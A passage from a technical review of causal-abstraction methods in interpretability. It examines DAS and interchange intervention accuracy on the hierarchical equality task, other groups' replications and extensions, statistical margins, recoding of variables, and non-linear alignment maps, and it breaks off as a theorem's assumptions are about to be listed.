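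### Can left equality be split into objects?

In a second search, Geiger and colleagues looked for the first object inside the dimensions that DAS had found for left equality, but they found no split on this task. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained another within those dimensions, using the interventions for the first-object algorithm. They assigned half of the dimensions, rounded up, to the first object.

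In the first layer of the 16-unit network, the second search scored 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51 for left-equality dimensions of size 1, 2 and 8. In the 32-unit network, it scored 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 for sizes 2, 4 and 16. The result at size 1 is weak evidence because half of one rounds up to one, which leaves nothing to split. The result at size 8 is important because two objects would have fitted at that size.

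In the BERT experiment, the same kind of search found two stored words, with an IIA of 0.97 at sizes 64 and 128 and 0.98 at size 256, all in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. Because the method can find stored objects, its failure to find them on the equality task is informative.

The whole-layer searches had already given different results in the two experiments. Searching all of BERT's ninth layer for a word's identity gave between 0.93 and 0.96, while searching the whole first layer of the equality networks for the first object gave about 0.50. Any dimensions inside left equality are also in the whole layer, so after that search failed, the second search, inside left equality, was expected to fail too. The second search is still useful because it covers fewer dimensions and is less likely to miss a split that exists.

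Geiger and colleagues conclude that the networks' representations of both equalities cannot be decomposed into representations of the four objects, but their table includes this test only for the first object within left equality. Although the task treats the two pairs alike, a network trained by gradient descent need not. In the 16-unit network at size 8, right equality gets the other half of the layer, which has room for representations of the third and fourth objects.

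### Why does the left-relation algorithm score lower?

If the both-relations algorithm fits exactly, the left-relation algorithm must also fit exactly with the same dimensions. Yet in the first layer of the 16-unit network at size 8, the both-relations algorithm scores 1.00 and the left-relation algorithm scores 0.90. The left-relation score comes from a different set of interventions, which might be harder, or the search for the left-relation algorithm might have missed a good rotation.

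We can check how much the different test sets could explain. The both-relations score is an average over three kinds of swap: left equality alone, right equality alone, and both together. If s is the share of left swaps, even a rotation that makes all its errors on left swaps must satisfy

IIA on left swaps ≥ 1 − (1 − overall IIA) / s.

The appendix to *Finding Alignments* describes a random choice between double and single swaps but does not give the proportions. If half the examples are double swaps and the rest are split equally between left and right, s is 1/4. Sutter and colleagues gave each kind of swap a probability of 1/3 in their own experiments. A published score of 1.00 could be as low as 0.995 before rounding, and rounding affects the other scores in the same way.

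| Size (16 units) | Both-relations score | Lowest IIA on left swaps if s = 1/3 | Lowest if s = 1/4 | Left-relation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

At size 1 the scores do not conflict, because the both-relations rotation could have done badly on left swaps and made up for it on the others. At size 8, however, the rotation that DAS found for the both-relations algorithm must get at least 98% of its left swaps right. The search for the left-relation algorithm could have used the same dimensions, but it reached only 0.90. The proportions alone could explain this gap only if left swaps made up about one in twenty of the both-relations examples. There is a smaller conflict at size 2 and none in the scores for the 32-unit network.

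This argument assumes that both columns describe the same trained network and that the two data sets contain similar pairs of base and source. The data sets could differ in how often each combination of equal and unequal pairs occurs. But this would produce the gap at size 8 only if cases that are rare in the both-relations data were very common in the left-relation data. That seems unlikely because both sets have equal numbers of True and False answers.

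Imperfect search is the better explanation, and the same paper contains an independent example of it. In BERT's ninth layer, one search for a word's identity chose 64 dimensions from all 768 and reached 0.94. A second search chose 64 dimensions from only the 128 that DAS had already found for the relation between the words, and it reached 0.97. With 128 dimensions, the scores were 0.93 and 0.98. The first search could have made any choice available to the second, so it had missed better alignments.

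The neuron baselines support the same conclusion. In the third layer, a block of adjacent neurons scored 0.57 for the left-relation algorithm, while DAS never scored above 0.50. Choosing whole neurons is a special case of choosing a rotation, so DAS could in principle have done at least as well. The higher baseline score contradicts the paper's statement that DAS beat the brute-force search for every algorithm, though doubt about that row of baseline scores weakens this evidence.

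The both-relations search may have done better, despite having more to match, because its data give it more guidance. In the 16-unit network at size 8, the two equalities together take up the whole layer, so left and right swaps test the same division of it, and an error on either helps to correct the rotation. The left-relation search uses only left swaps. Geiger and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple check would be to score the both-relations rotation on the left-relation data without further search.

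In BERT, as expected, the algorithm with variables for both the relation between the words and negation never scored higher than the algorithm with only the relation variable. In the seventh layer, for example, the scores at size 64 were 0.65 with both variables and 0.88 with the relation variable alone. Adding a variable therefore does not generally cause the reversal seen on the equality task.

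In the 16-unit network, the gap between the two algorithms' IIA scores at size 8 mostly reflects the difference between two searches, and the left-relation algorithm's true best score is probably at least 0.98. It would therefore be a mistake to read the ranking of these scores as a guide to which algorithm approximates the network better, although Geiger and colleagues suggest reading IIA rankings this way.

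The same arithmetic gives a lower bound for right equality, which the decomposition test did not cover. At size 2, the both-relations score of 0.97 implies an IIA of at least 0.86 on right swaps if they make up a quarter of the data. This exceeds the 0.75 limit for a layer that only copies the objects, so this network's representation of right equality is probably not just a copy of the two objects either.

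### Repeating the experiment

Geiger and colleagues report that they repeated the equality experiment with pyvene, a software library for interventions on neural networks. In the accompanying notebook, Geiger trains a new network with three hidden layers of 16 units on about a million examples. After three passes through the data, its accuracy is 99.6%, and it does equally well on 10,000 examples with new vectors. Repeating the experiment helps check the code, but it isn't independent confirmation because the same group did it.

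Sutter and colleagues provide a more independent test. They trained their own 16-unit networks and ran DAS with orthogonal matrices, as in the original experiment. Their searches used 1.28 million interventions and up to 50 passes through the data, compared with 640,000 interventions and ten passes in 2023. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds and measured IIA on 10,000 interventions not used in the search.

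The main pattern held with longer searches and unseen test data. The both-relations and left-relation algorithms fitted much worse in the third layer, and the first-object algorithm stayed near 50%. The original pattern is therefore unlikely to have come from a short search or from scoring on the training interventions. The limit of 0.75 also predicts the drop in the third layer for any network with this kind of output step.

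The fall may occur at different depths in the two experiments. Sutter and colleagues describe a substantial fall in the third layer, whereas in the 2023 results most of the fall had happened by the second layer. Networks trained on the same task may merge the two equalities at different depths. The original experiment could not have shown this because its three searches all used the same trained network.

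## What does a partial fit show?

Many scores in the trained networks lie between chance and 1. For example, the left-relation algorithm reached 0.90 in the first layer of the smaller network, and the both-relations algorithm reached 0.67 in the second layer of the larger one. These scores are harder to interpret than ordinary accuracies because many swaps require no change in the network's answer.

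### The scale starts at one half

Suppose we swap only left equality, and the left pair is equal in half of the bases and, independently, in half of the sources. Half of the time, base and source have the same left equality, so the swap doesn't change the algorithm's answer. In the other half, the swap flips the answer. An intervention with no effect on the network matches the algorithm only in the first half, so its IIA is 0.50.

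In general,

IIA = (k + c) / 2,

where k is the share of correct answers when no change is required, and c is the share of required changes that occur. If k is 1, then c = 2 × IIA − 1. An IIA of 0.90 then means that 80% of the required changes occurred, 0.67 means 34%, and 0.55 means only 10%.

Because k can't exceed 1, these percentages are minimums. When we assigned left equality to h₁ alone in the hand-built network, the IIA was 0.69, which means at least about 38% of the required changes occurred. In fact, 50% did (64 of 128). The other 128 combinations required no change, but the network got 16 of them wrong. In those 16, the base's left pair is (1, 0) and the source's is (0, 1). Both pairs are unequal, but the swap sets h₁ to 0 while h₂ is already 0, so the later layers treat the pair as equal.

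An intervention can score 0.50 because it swapped too little to have an effect or because it swapped too much. If we swap an entire layer, the network gives the source's answer. This matches the left-relation algorithm's answer whenever base and source have the same right equality, which is half of the time.

The mix of inputs also affects the score. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the task with three shapes. If all 81 inputs are equally common, a third of the pairs are equal, and an intervention that does nothing scores 5/9, or 0.56. With ten shapes, it would score 0.82.

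### An average over interventions

*Causal Abstraction* also formally defines partial fits, as approximate transformations. The definition requires three choices: a measure of how close the translated state of the network is to the state of the algorithm, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the results into one number. For IIA, the measure is 1 if the final answers agree and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average. In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues read an IIA of α as "α-on-average" approximate abstraction.

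Beckers and colleagues had earlier proposed a different statistic, the largest distance over all interventions. When there are only two possible answers, a single mismatch gives the worst possible score, so this measure can't distinguish a nearly perfect fit from a useless one. The average can distinguish them, but it doesn't show where the mismatches are.

Two networks can both have an IIA of 0.90 but fail in different ways. In the first, every swap into a certain tenth of the bases fails and all other swaps succeed, so the algorithm describes the network exactly on nine inputs out of ten, and the network does something else on the rest. In the second, every base fails with a tenth of the sources, so the algorithm doesn't describe the network exactly on any base.

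### The second layer of the hand-built network

The hand-built network shows how a partial fit can arise even when we know that the network follows the algorithm. Its second hidden layer holds ReLU(D₁ − D₂), ReLU(D₂ − D₁), D₁ and D₂, where D₁ and D₂ are the differences within the left and right pairs. The third unit carries the left difference, so it is the obvious candidate for left equality. If we replace it with the source's value D₁′ and keep the rest of the base's layer, the output becomes

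y = ReLU(|D₁ − D₂| − 0.99(D₁′ + D₂)).

This uses the corrected weights of −0.99. There are eight cases:

| Left pair of the base | Right pair of the base | Left pair of the source | Sum before the last ReLU | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer | Change required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | equal | 0 | True | True | no |
| equal | equal | unequal | −0.99 | True | False | yes |
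| equal | unequal | equal | 0.01 | False | False | no |
| equal | unequal | unequal | −0.98 | True | True | yes |
| unequal | equal | unequal | 0.01 | False | False | no |
| unequal | equal | equal | 1 | False | True | yes |
| unequal | unequal | unequal | −1.98 | True | True | no |
| unequal | unequal | equal | −0.99 | True | False | yes |

The network matches the both-relations algorithm in five of the eight cases (an IIA of 0.63), but in only one of the four cases that require a change. The first two units already hold the result of comparing the base's two differences, and swapping the third unit doesn't update that result.

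A better alignment, which swaps the first unit along with the third, raises the IIA slightly, to 11/16, or 0.69. No rotation can raise it above 0.75, the limit derived earlier for the last hidden layer of the trained networks. But the same algorithm fits one layer earlier with an IIA of 1.00.

The errors in the table also follow a clear pattern. If the base has an equal left pair and an unequal right pair, the swap works with every source. With any other base, every required change fails. With the same alignment and network, an experimenter would therefore report an IIA of 1.00 after drawing only bases of the first kind, and 0 after drawing only the other bases with sources that change left equality.

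### Scores from different tests

Experimenters test each algorithm by swapping that algorithm's variables, so two algorithms' scores come from different sets of interventions. In the earlier example of a layer with a backup copy of each equality, the left-relation and right-relation algorithms both have an IIA of 1.00. Double swaps fail a quarter of the time in that layer, so the both-relations algorithm scores 0.88 if they make up half of its test and 0.92 if they make up a third.

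The both-relations algorithm scores lower because it also predicts what happens when both equalities change, which the other two don't. An algorithm with fewer variables can be tested in fewer ways. One with no intermediate variables has an IIA equal to the network's ordinary accuracy, which is 1.00 for any network that solves the task. If we chose algorithms only by their IIA, we could therefore never find a better one than this, even though it describes nothing about the network's intermediate steps.

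### Different algorithms for different inputs

One response is to measure how informative a description is as well as how well it fits. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) do this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their combined model divides the inputs into groups and describes the network with a different algorithm on each group. One of these algorithms can be the "trivial model", whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. The *strength* of a combined model is the share of inputs that it assigns to algorithms other than the trivial model.

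They first run DAS separately for each candidate algorithm and keep the alignments it finds. They then divide up the inputs as follows:

1. For each candidate, take every pair of inputs and swap in both directions. The pair's score is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps match the candidate.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they do with all the others, and add them to a group in that order for as long as the group's average score stays above a chosen threshold.
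3. Give the largest group to the candidate that produced it, and repeat with the remaining inputs.
4. Assign any inputs left at the end to the trivial model.

The method was tested on two toy tasks with GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers. In the first, the model was trained to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Each candidate algorithm stores either a single number or the sum of two. The single numbers fitted well up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the complete sum did. Between those layers, several candidates fitted partially. X + Y fitted better than the other two-number sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at Y it has access to X but not to Z.

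Pîslar and colleagues conclude from these intermediate scores that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. The averages alone don't establish this, since the layers could instead hold a noisy partial sum for every input. The results for combinations of candidates are better evidence. In layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than any of their individual members at thresholds between 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.8.

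The second task was to evaluate Boolean expressions. Each joins two truth values, X and Y, with AND or OR, with an optional negation before each value and before the whole expression. There are 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, no single candidate covered more than 50% of the inputs at an IIA of 1.00. A combination that pairs X with the value of X after its own negation covered 75%. Another, which pairs the negation before X with the value of X after both its own negation and the outer one, covered 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, every candidate and combination again covered all inputs.

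This shows the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, but the Boolean figures need a baseline that the paper doesn't give. An alignment for X that has no effect on the network would still get a perfect score on the 32 inputs where X is True, which are half of the total, because swapping X never requires a change there. An equally empty alignment for a second variable would cover half of the rest, for a total of 75%. The published 75% is therefore no better than the baseline, while the 88% exceeds it by eight inputs. We can't determine from the coverage figure alone whether the alignments behind the 75% are empty.

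The threshold of 0.8 is also only slightly above the 0.75 scored by leaving the answer unchanged after every swap of X. X affects the answer on only half of the Boolean inputs, because "False AND X" is False whatever X is, and only a quarter of all swaps of X should change the answer. In the addition task, swapping a single number should change the answer unless the base and source have the same number in that position, so leaving the answer unchanged scores only 0.10. The same IIA can therefore be close to the score for leaving the answer unchanged for one algorithm and far above it for another.

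The same problem would arise on the hierarchical equality task. If the third unit in the second layer of the hand-built network is assigned to left equality, the largest groups of inputs with a perfect score are the eight with an equal left pair and the eight with an unequal left pair. Left equality has the same value throughout each group, so no swap within a group requires the output to change. A coverage figure for left equality is informative only if the covered inputs include both equal and unequal left pairs.

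Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use similar groups to find what an algorithm is missing. They trained GPT-2 small to 99.7% accuracy on a task that, like hierarchical equality, combines comparisons between objects. The answer is True if two particular pairs are both unequal, or if a third pair is equal. They deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, and DAS found a place in layer 7 where this algorithm fitted with an IIA of about 0.78.

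They then looked for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs of inputs matched in both directions. In most of the group's inputs, at least one of the first two pairs was equal, so the answer depended only on the third pair. In most of the inputs outside the group, the first two pairs were both unequal, which makes the answer True whatever the third pair is. This suggests that the place in layer 7 held the result of the third comparison, not the answer.

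The size of the score supports this reading. Each of the three comparisons is True half of the time. If we swap a variable that holds exactly the third comparison and test it as though it held the answer, the expected IIA is 0.81. The observed 0.78 is close to what an almost exact copy of the third comparison would produce, so it need not come from an imprecise copy of the answer.

Li and colleagues checked that the groups weren't an accident of the sample by training classifiers that could predict which group a new input belonged to. They then added a variable for the first two comparisons together and repeated the procedure, which identified one of those comparisons as the next missing variable. A partial fit can thus help an experimenter find a better algorithm, provided they look at which swaps fail.

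### Choosing between close scores

An IIA is also an estimate from a limited number of swaps, so a small difference between two algorithms may be due to chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts standard statistical methods to scores of this kind. The simplest result applies to n independently drawn swaps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score differs from the true average by no more than

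√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.014 for the 10,000 test swaps that Sutter and colleagues used, and 0.010 for the 19,200 in the original DAS experiment's test set. The published DAS scores were computed from 640,000 swaps, for which the margin would be below 0.002, although the formula doesn't strictly apply to swaps used to choose the rotation.

An experimenter who picks the best of several results needs a wider margin. A simple correction divides δ by the number of candidates. The three algorithms' DAS scores come from 162 searches, counting three random starts for each combination of algorithm, layer and size. Correcting for all 162 raises the margin on 19,200 test swaps only from 0.010 to 0.015. An experimenter who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good also needs a wider margin, and Asiaee provides margins that remain valid in that case.

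When two candidates are close, Asiaee recommends testing both on the same inputs and interventions and estimating the average difference directly. One experiment compared two ways of shrinking a network that recognises handwritten digits. The two smaller networks' rates of disagreement with the original differed by 0.033. A simple method of calculating the margin of error gave 0.067, too wide to tell them apart, while a method that adapts to the variation in the data gave 0.016, narrow enough to establish a difference.

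A paired test would suit the both-relations and left-relation algorithms, because an experimenter could run both rotations on the same left swaps. It would work less directly for the first-object algorithm, which often requires a different answer.

The guarantees hold only for the chosen distribution of interventions. In the digit experiments, each swap replaced randomly selected hidden units. When each unit had a 10% chance of being selected, the best of the shrunken networks scored 0.99. At 50%, it scored 0.69. So if two algorithms are scored on different distributions, their scores can differ by much more than their margins of error even when neither algorithm is the better description.

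Asiaee also distinguishes between estimating a score reliably and establishing that an abstraction captures the causal structure of interest, and his method addresses only the first. It takes the alignment as given, so it can't detect a better one that the search missed. On the hierarchical equality task, a missed alignment is the larger problem. In the smaller network, the left-relation search scored about 0.08 below what the both-relations rotation implies is possible, which is about five times the widest margin calculated here for the equality experiments.

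## Can two fitting algorithms be one computation described with different variables?

The hierarchical equality task involves three truth values: left equality, right equality and the answer. Any two of them determine the third, so an algorithm that stores left and right equality holds the same information as one that stores left equality and the answer. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues use this pair of algorithms to ask how freely we may choose the variables we use to describe a system.

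### Recoding the variables

The left-and-answer algorithm has two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂ (unrelated to the differences with those names in the hand-built network). D₁ is left equality, and D₂ is the answer, which the algorithm computes from all four objects in one step. The output copies D₂, and nothing in the algorithm depends on D₁.

Now define two new variables, V₁ = D₁ and V₂ = (D₁ = D₂). There are four cases:

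| Left pair | Right pair | D₁ | D₂ | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | True | True | True | True |
| equal | unequal | True | False | True | False |
| unequal | equal | False | False | False | True |
| unequal | unequal | False | True | False | False |

V₂ is True exactly when the right pair is equal, so V₁ and V₂ are the two variables of the both-relations algorithm. Each row has a different combination of V₁ and V₂, so we can also reverse the recoding, with D₁ = V₁ and D₂ = (V₁ = V₂). Geiger and colleagues call an invertible recoding like this a *translation*.

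The two algorithms differ in what happens when one variable changes and the other stays fixed. Suppose both pairs are equal, so all four variables are True. If we change D₁ alone, D₂ is still True and so is the output. If we change V₁ alone, it no longer matches V₂, so the output becomes False. Changing V₁ while holding V₂ fixed means changing both D₁ and D₂.

| What changes | Left-and-answer variables | Both-relations variables | Output |
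|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equality | D₁ alone | V₁ and V₂ | unchanged |
| Left equality and the answer | D₁ and D₂ | V₁ alone | flips |
| Right equality and the answer | D₂ alone | V₂ alone | flips |

Both algorithms allow all three changes, but only the last changes a single variable in both. The choice of variables can change the result of an interchange intervention. With (B, B, C, D) as the base and (A, B, C, C) as the source, swapping in the source's left equality gives True in the both-relations algorithm. In the left-and-answer algorithm, the same swap gives False because D₂ keeps its base value.

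No experiment described so far tested the left-and-answer algorithm, and IIA would be a poor test of it because IIA compares only final answers. D₁ never affects the output, so an experimenter using IIA could assign D₁ to any dimensions that the network ignores. The formal definition of causal abstraction is stricter. It requires the values of all the variables to match, so the dimensions assigned to D₁ must at least encode left equality.

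### Intervening through a translation

We have to replace the rules for both D₁ and D₂ to set V₁ inside the left-and-answer algorithm. To set V₁ to True, we hold D₁ at True and change the rule for D₂ to (y = z), because the answer is then True exactly when the right pair is equal. To set V₁ to False, we hold D₁ at False and change the rule for D₂ to (y ≠ z). Geiger and colleagues mistakenly label the procedure for True as the one that sets left equality to 0.

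They allow such rule replacements as interventions if the replacements combine as ordinary interventions do. For example, setting two different variables must have the same result in either order. Suppose we set V₁ to True and V₂ to False. Setting V₁ first changes the rule for D₂ to (y = z), and setting V₂ then fixes D₂ at False. Setting V₂ first makes D₂ the opposite of left equality, and setting V₁ to True then makes D₂ False. Both orders end with D₁ = True and D₂ = False.

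On their account, a system *implements* an algorithm if we can translate the system's variables and then group them, ignoring some distinctions, so that the algorithm is an exact simplification of the result. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we allow. If we allow the recoding above, the left-and-answer algorithm implements the both-relations algorithm. If we allow only rotations, whether it does depends on how the system encodes its variables.

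### When do rotations separate the two algorithms?

Suppose a layer contains a plane in which left and right equality lie along perpendicular directions. Let l be 1 if the left pair is equal and −1 if it is unequal, and let r do the same for the right pair. The four states are the corners of a square, or of a rectangle if the two directions have different scales. The answer is True at the ends of one diagonal, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and False at the ends of the other.

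No direction in this plane separates the True states from the False states. Along a direction with weights a and b, a state's position is al + br. The True states lie at a + b and −(a + b), and the False states lie at a − b and −(a − b). Each pair is centred on 0, so no threshold can put the True pair on one side and the False pair on the other, even if we rotate or stretch the plane.

A non-linear map can make the second coordinate 1 when the answer is True and −1 when it is False. For instance, we can reverse the sign of r where l < 0 and leave the rest of the plane unchanged. This exchanges the corners (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and applying the map again restores the original plane. A smooth alternative rotates a disc around those two corners by half a turn, with the rotation fading to zero towards the disc's edge.

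It may seem to follow that a search restricted to rotations could never fit the left-and-answer algorithm to this layer. But the definition of an alignment doesn't require a threshold, and a rotation can sometimes fit both algorithms. Suppose the later layers answer True when |l + r| is greater than 1, which they can compute with two ReLU units. Let us rotate the plane as follows:

d₁ = 0.8l − 0.6r, d₂ = 0.6l + 0.8r.

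| Left pair | Right pair | d₁ | d₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0.2 | 1.4 | True |
| equal | unequal | 1.4 | −0.2 | False |
| unequal | equal | −1.4 | 0.2 | False |
| unequal | unequal | −0.2 | −1.4 | True |

Here d₁ is positive exactly when the left pair is equal, and d₂ is far from 0 exactly when the answer is True. In these coordinates, l + r = 0.2d₁ + 1.4d₂. The first term is at most 0.28 in size, and the second is 1.96 in size when d₂ comes from a True input and 0.28 when it comes from a False one. After any swap, |l + r| is therefore at least 1.68 in the True case and at most 0.56 in the False case, so the answer depends only on d₂. The left-and-answer algorithm behaves the same way, so it fits exactly. The both-relations algorithm also fits exactly, with l and r as its variables.

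The rotated fit depends on how the network responds to states that no input produces. For example, when only the left pair is equal in the base and both pairs are unequal in the source, swapping d₁ gives l = −0.28 and r = −0.04. The left-and-answer algorithm requires False here, and the network above outputs False. But a network that tests whether l and r have the same sign outputs True, so this rotation fails in that network.

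An experimenter could rule out such fits by requiring every swap to end in a state that some input produces, though ordinary DAS doesn't require this. Only coordinates along the sides of the rectangle meet this condition, because every swap leads from corner to corner only if the corners take just two values on each axis.

Linear maps do separate the algorithms in the reverse case. Suppose a layer holds left equality and the finished answer on perpendicular directions, and the later layers read the answer with a threshold. The four combinations of these values form a rectangle, and right equality has the same value at opposite corners. As in the third layer of the trained networks, no linear map can raise the both-relations algorithm's IIA for swaps of left equality above 0.75 on balanced data. The both-relations algorithm reached 1.00 in the first layer of the trained 16-unit network, so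 that layer cannot be of this kind.

### Reasons for and against linear maps

Geiger and colleagues give a practical reason for preferring linear maps. If a weighted sum can recover information from a layer, later parts of the system can probably use that information easily. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that encode variables non-linearly after being trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In those networks, a vector's direction encodes a symbol and the vector's order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position.

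Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also be too permissive. They imagine a language model with an added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this neuron into one coordinate with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping that coordinate then makes gender appear to determine the verb's number, although the model never uses gender for this. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

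Whether a swap can change the verb depends on the sizes of the activations. Suppose the verb coordinate is −1 for singular and positive for plural, and the idle neuron is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. If we use a direction halfway between the two and swap the value along it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the verb coordinate moves from −1 to 0, the boundary between singular and plural. No other rotation moves it further. If the neuron's values were −2 and 2, the same swap would move the verb coordinate to 1 and make the verb plural. A linear map that stretches as well as rotates can make the verb plural even with the smaller values.

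Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models by rotating a layer and then applying a linear map to just two of its dimensions. In the language model Pythia-1B, swapping a coordinate that separated male from female subjects shifted the following verb between singular and plural. The effect was weaker with rotation alone.

They also looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed to find it. With the more flexible map, they found a plane that controlled the tens digit. But when they removed that plane from the layer, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use the plane to carry, but it isn't proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

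Left equality is harder to imitate in this way. A direction that stood in for it would have to make the answer agree with right equality at one end and disagree at the other. If the network solves the task, inputs whose states lie clearly towards the first end must have an equal left pair, and those clearly towards the other end must have an unequal one, so the direction carries left equality itself. The exception is a dormant direction, which stays near 0 on ordinary inputs and affects the answer only when an intervention pushes it away from 0. High accuracy alone doesn't rule this out.

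### Does every system implement every computation?

Philosophers have long disputed which maps to allow. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple theories of implementation are too permissive. If a system implements a program whenever we can match its successive states to the program's, then almost anything implements almost any program, because we can draw up the matches afterwards.

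David Chalmers replied that a computational state has several components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the system, and that the causal relations between those parts must match those in the program. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise.

But a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* brings the problem back. If every invertible map is allowed, then under mild conditions any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The next section examines this theorem.

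Geiger and colleagues consider excluding such maps either by admitting only "natural" ones, or by starting from an independent theory of what a system's internal states represent and rejecting algorithms that don't match it. They point out that both approaches need something beyond the idea that causal explanation is about manipulation and control. By that standard, even a very complicated map works, because it shows how to control the system in the algorithm's terms and lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone.

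They also offer a more favourable view of the theorem. Other mathematical results show that any agent that behaves in a certain way must have a corresponding internal structure, and researchers usually welcome these as discoveries about the agent. The proof of the triviality theorem can likewise be used to construct the interventions that control a network through a given algorithm.

So they accept the broad definition and distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. In their view, people who deny that the left-and-answer algorithm implements the both-relations algorithm are making a judgement about good explanation. How good an explanation is depends largely on whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs and after further learning.

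This answer is consistent, but if any translation is allowed, saying that the network implements the both-relations algorithm adds little to saying that it solves the task. The original DAS result is informative because it reports a fit under rotations, with a stated number of dimensions. A claim about implementation needs to specify both the kind of transformation allowed and the number of dimensions.

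Another reason to restrict the maps, which doesn't depend on a theory of naturalness or content, is that if a map can perform a step of the task, we may attribute to the network a step that it never takes. The left-and-answer algorithm has no separate step that compares the right pair, so we have to supply one when we set V₁. Similarly, the non-linear map in the rectangle reverses r when l is negative, which amounts to comparing the two equalities. A rotation cannot make this comparison by itself, although the example with |l + r| shows that it can use one that the later layers make.

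Geiger and colleagues recognise that a broad definition makes representations more abstract. They argue that in the left-and-answer algorithm, the representation of left equality as the both-relations algorithm uses it is the operation that sets V₁, and cannot be just a set of states. If the left pair is equal, setting V₁ to True does not change the algorithm's behaviour, while setting it to False reverses the answer. A critic can reply that the operation works only because it includes the missing comparison.

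### Which actions count as changing one variable?

Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) makes the set of allowed interventions part of the definition of an abstraction. When high-level variables are not logically independent, some combinations of their values are contradictory. For example, in a layer that holds only the two equalities, we cannot set left equality, right equality and the result of comparing them to True, True and False. We have to choose two of the three as variables, and that choice determines which changes count as changes to a single variable.

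Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) warn in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that such choices can make a causal claim impossible to refute. In their example, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar makes B equal to 5, but A changes. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his experiment only when the result agrees with her prediction.

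The same could happen with our two algorithms. A supporter of the left-and-answer algorithm could reject any change to left equality that also changes the answer, on the grounds that it changes two variables. A supporter of the both-relations algorithm could reject any change to left equality that also affects right equality, so neither supporter could ever be proved wrong.

One of their examples has the same structure as the four states here. A single variable takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and we recode it as two bits, so that 1 becomes (0, 0), 2 becomes (0, 1), and so on. The two-bit model is a valid abstraction by an established definition, and it implies that setting the second bit to 0 leaves the first bit random. But setting the original variable to 1 always makes both bits 0. If we count this action as setting only the second bit, the model's prediction is wrong.

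Jørgensen and colleagues also see a regress in causal abstraction. To know which high-level intervention we have performed, we translate from a low-level one, but identifying that low-level intervention seems to require a still lower level. They exempt artificial neural networks because a network is built as a causal model, and it is clear what overwriting a neuron's activation means.

The exception determines what happens to the neurons, but not how to describe it. In the rectangle, swapping l and swapping d₁ are both unambiguous operations on activations, but an experimenter could describe either one as changing left equality. To make the test fair, the experimenter has to fix the class of maps in advance, find the alignment on one set of swaps and score it on another.

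### The forum puzzle

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, raises a different objection. It describes a system with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. A middle variable copies X₁, and the output copies the middle variable, so X₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The proposed abstraction is a chain of three variables in which each copies the one before. We match its first variable to X₂, and the other two to the middle variable and the output. Since X₁ and X₂ are always equal, the chain gives the right output on both possible inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). It also gives the right output when we set the middle variable to 0 or 1. The abstraction passes, even though X₁, not X₂, causes the output. On the input (1, 0), which never occurs, the system would output 1 and the chain would give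 0.

Changing X₂ alone would reveal the mistake, but the puzzle doesn't allow this. A footnote in the post says the reader can treat the two inputs as a single variable with two possible values. No permitted intervention then separates them.

One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about the range of inputs, and that for any abstraction one can construct a system that departs from it on some new input. The post's author agreed, but said the main point was that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the two inputs where its predictions are correct. Another commenter suggested adding the condition X₁ = X₂ to the explanation. The author answered that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation good.

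The reply about assumptions is enough to defend predictions within the tested range. But experimenters often also want to claim that the matched variable is the one the system uses, and the reply doesn't justify that.

Badly chosen test inputs can cause the same problem in the hierarchical equality task. If the right pair is equal in every base and every source, left equality always has the same value as the final answer, so a direction that holds only the final answer passes every test for left equality. Adding inputs with an unequal right pair makes it possible to distinguish the two. For example, if the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, D, E, E), left equality is True in both, so swapping it should leave the answer at False, while swapping the final answer changes it to True.

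## Does the ranking of the algorithms survive a more flexible search?

Most of the scores so far come from rotations, which are linear maps of a layer's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al.) repeats the equality experiment with non-linear maps, and only part of the ranking survives. The left-relation algorithm now matches the both-relations algorithm, and each fits all three layers almost perfectly. The first-object algorithm stays near 50%, although a theorem in the paper implies that, under certain conditions, some map would fit it perfectly too.

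### The theorem

If an alignment map can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task exactly fits every network that solves the task. The assumptions are:
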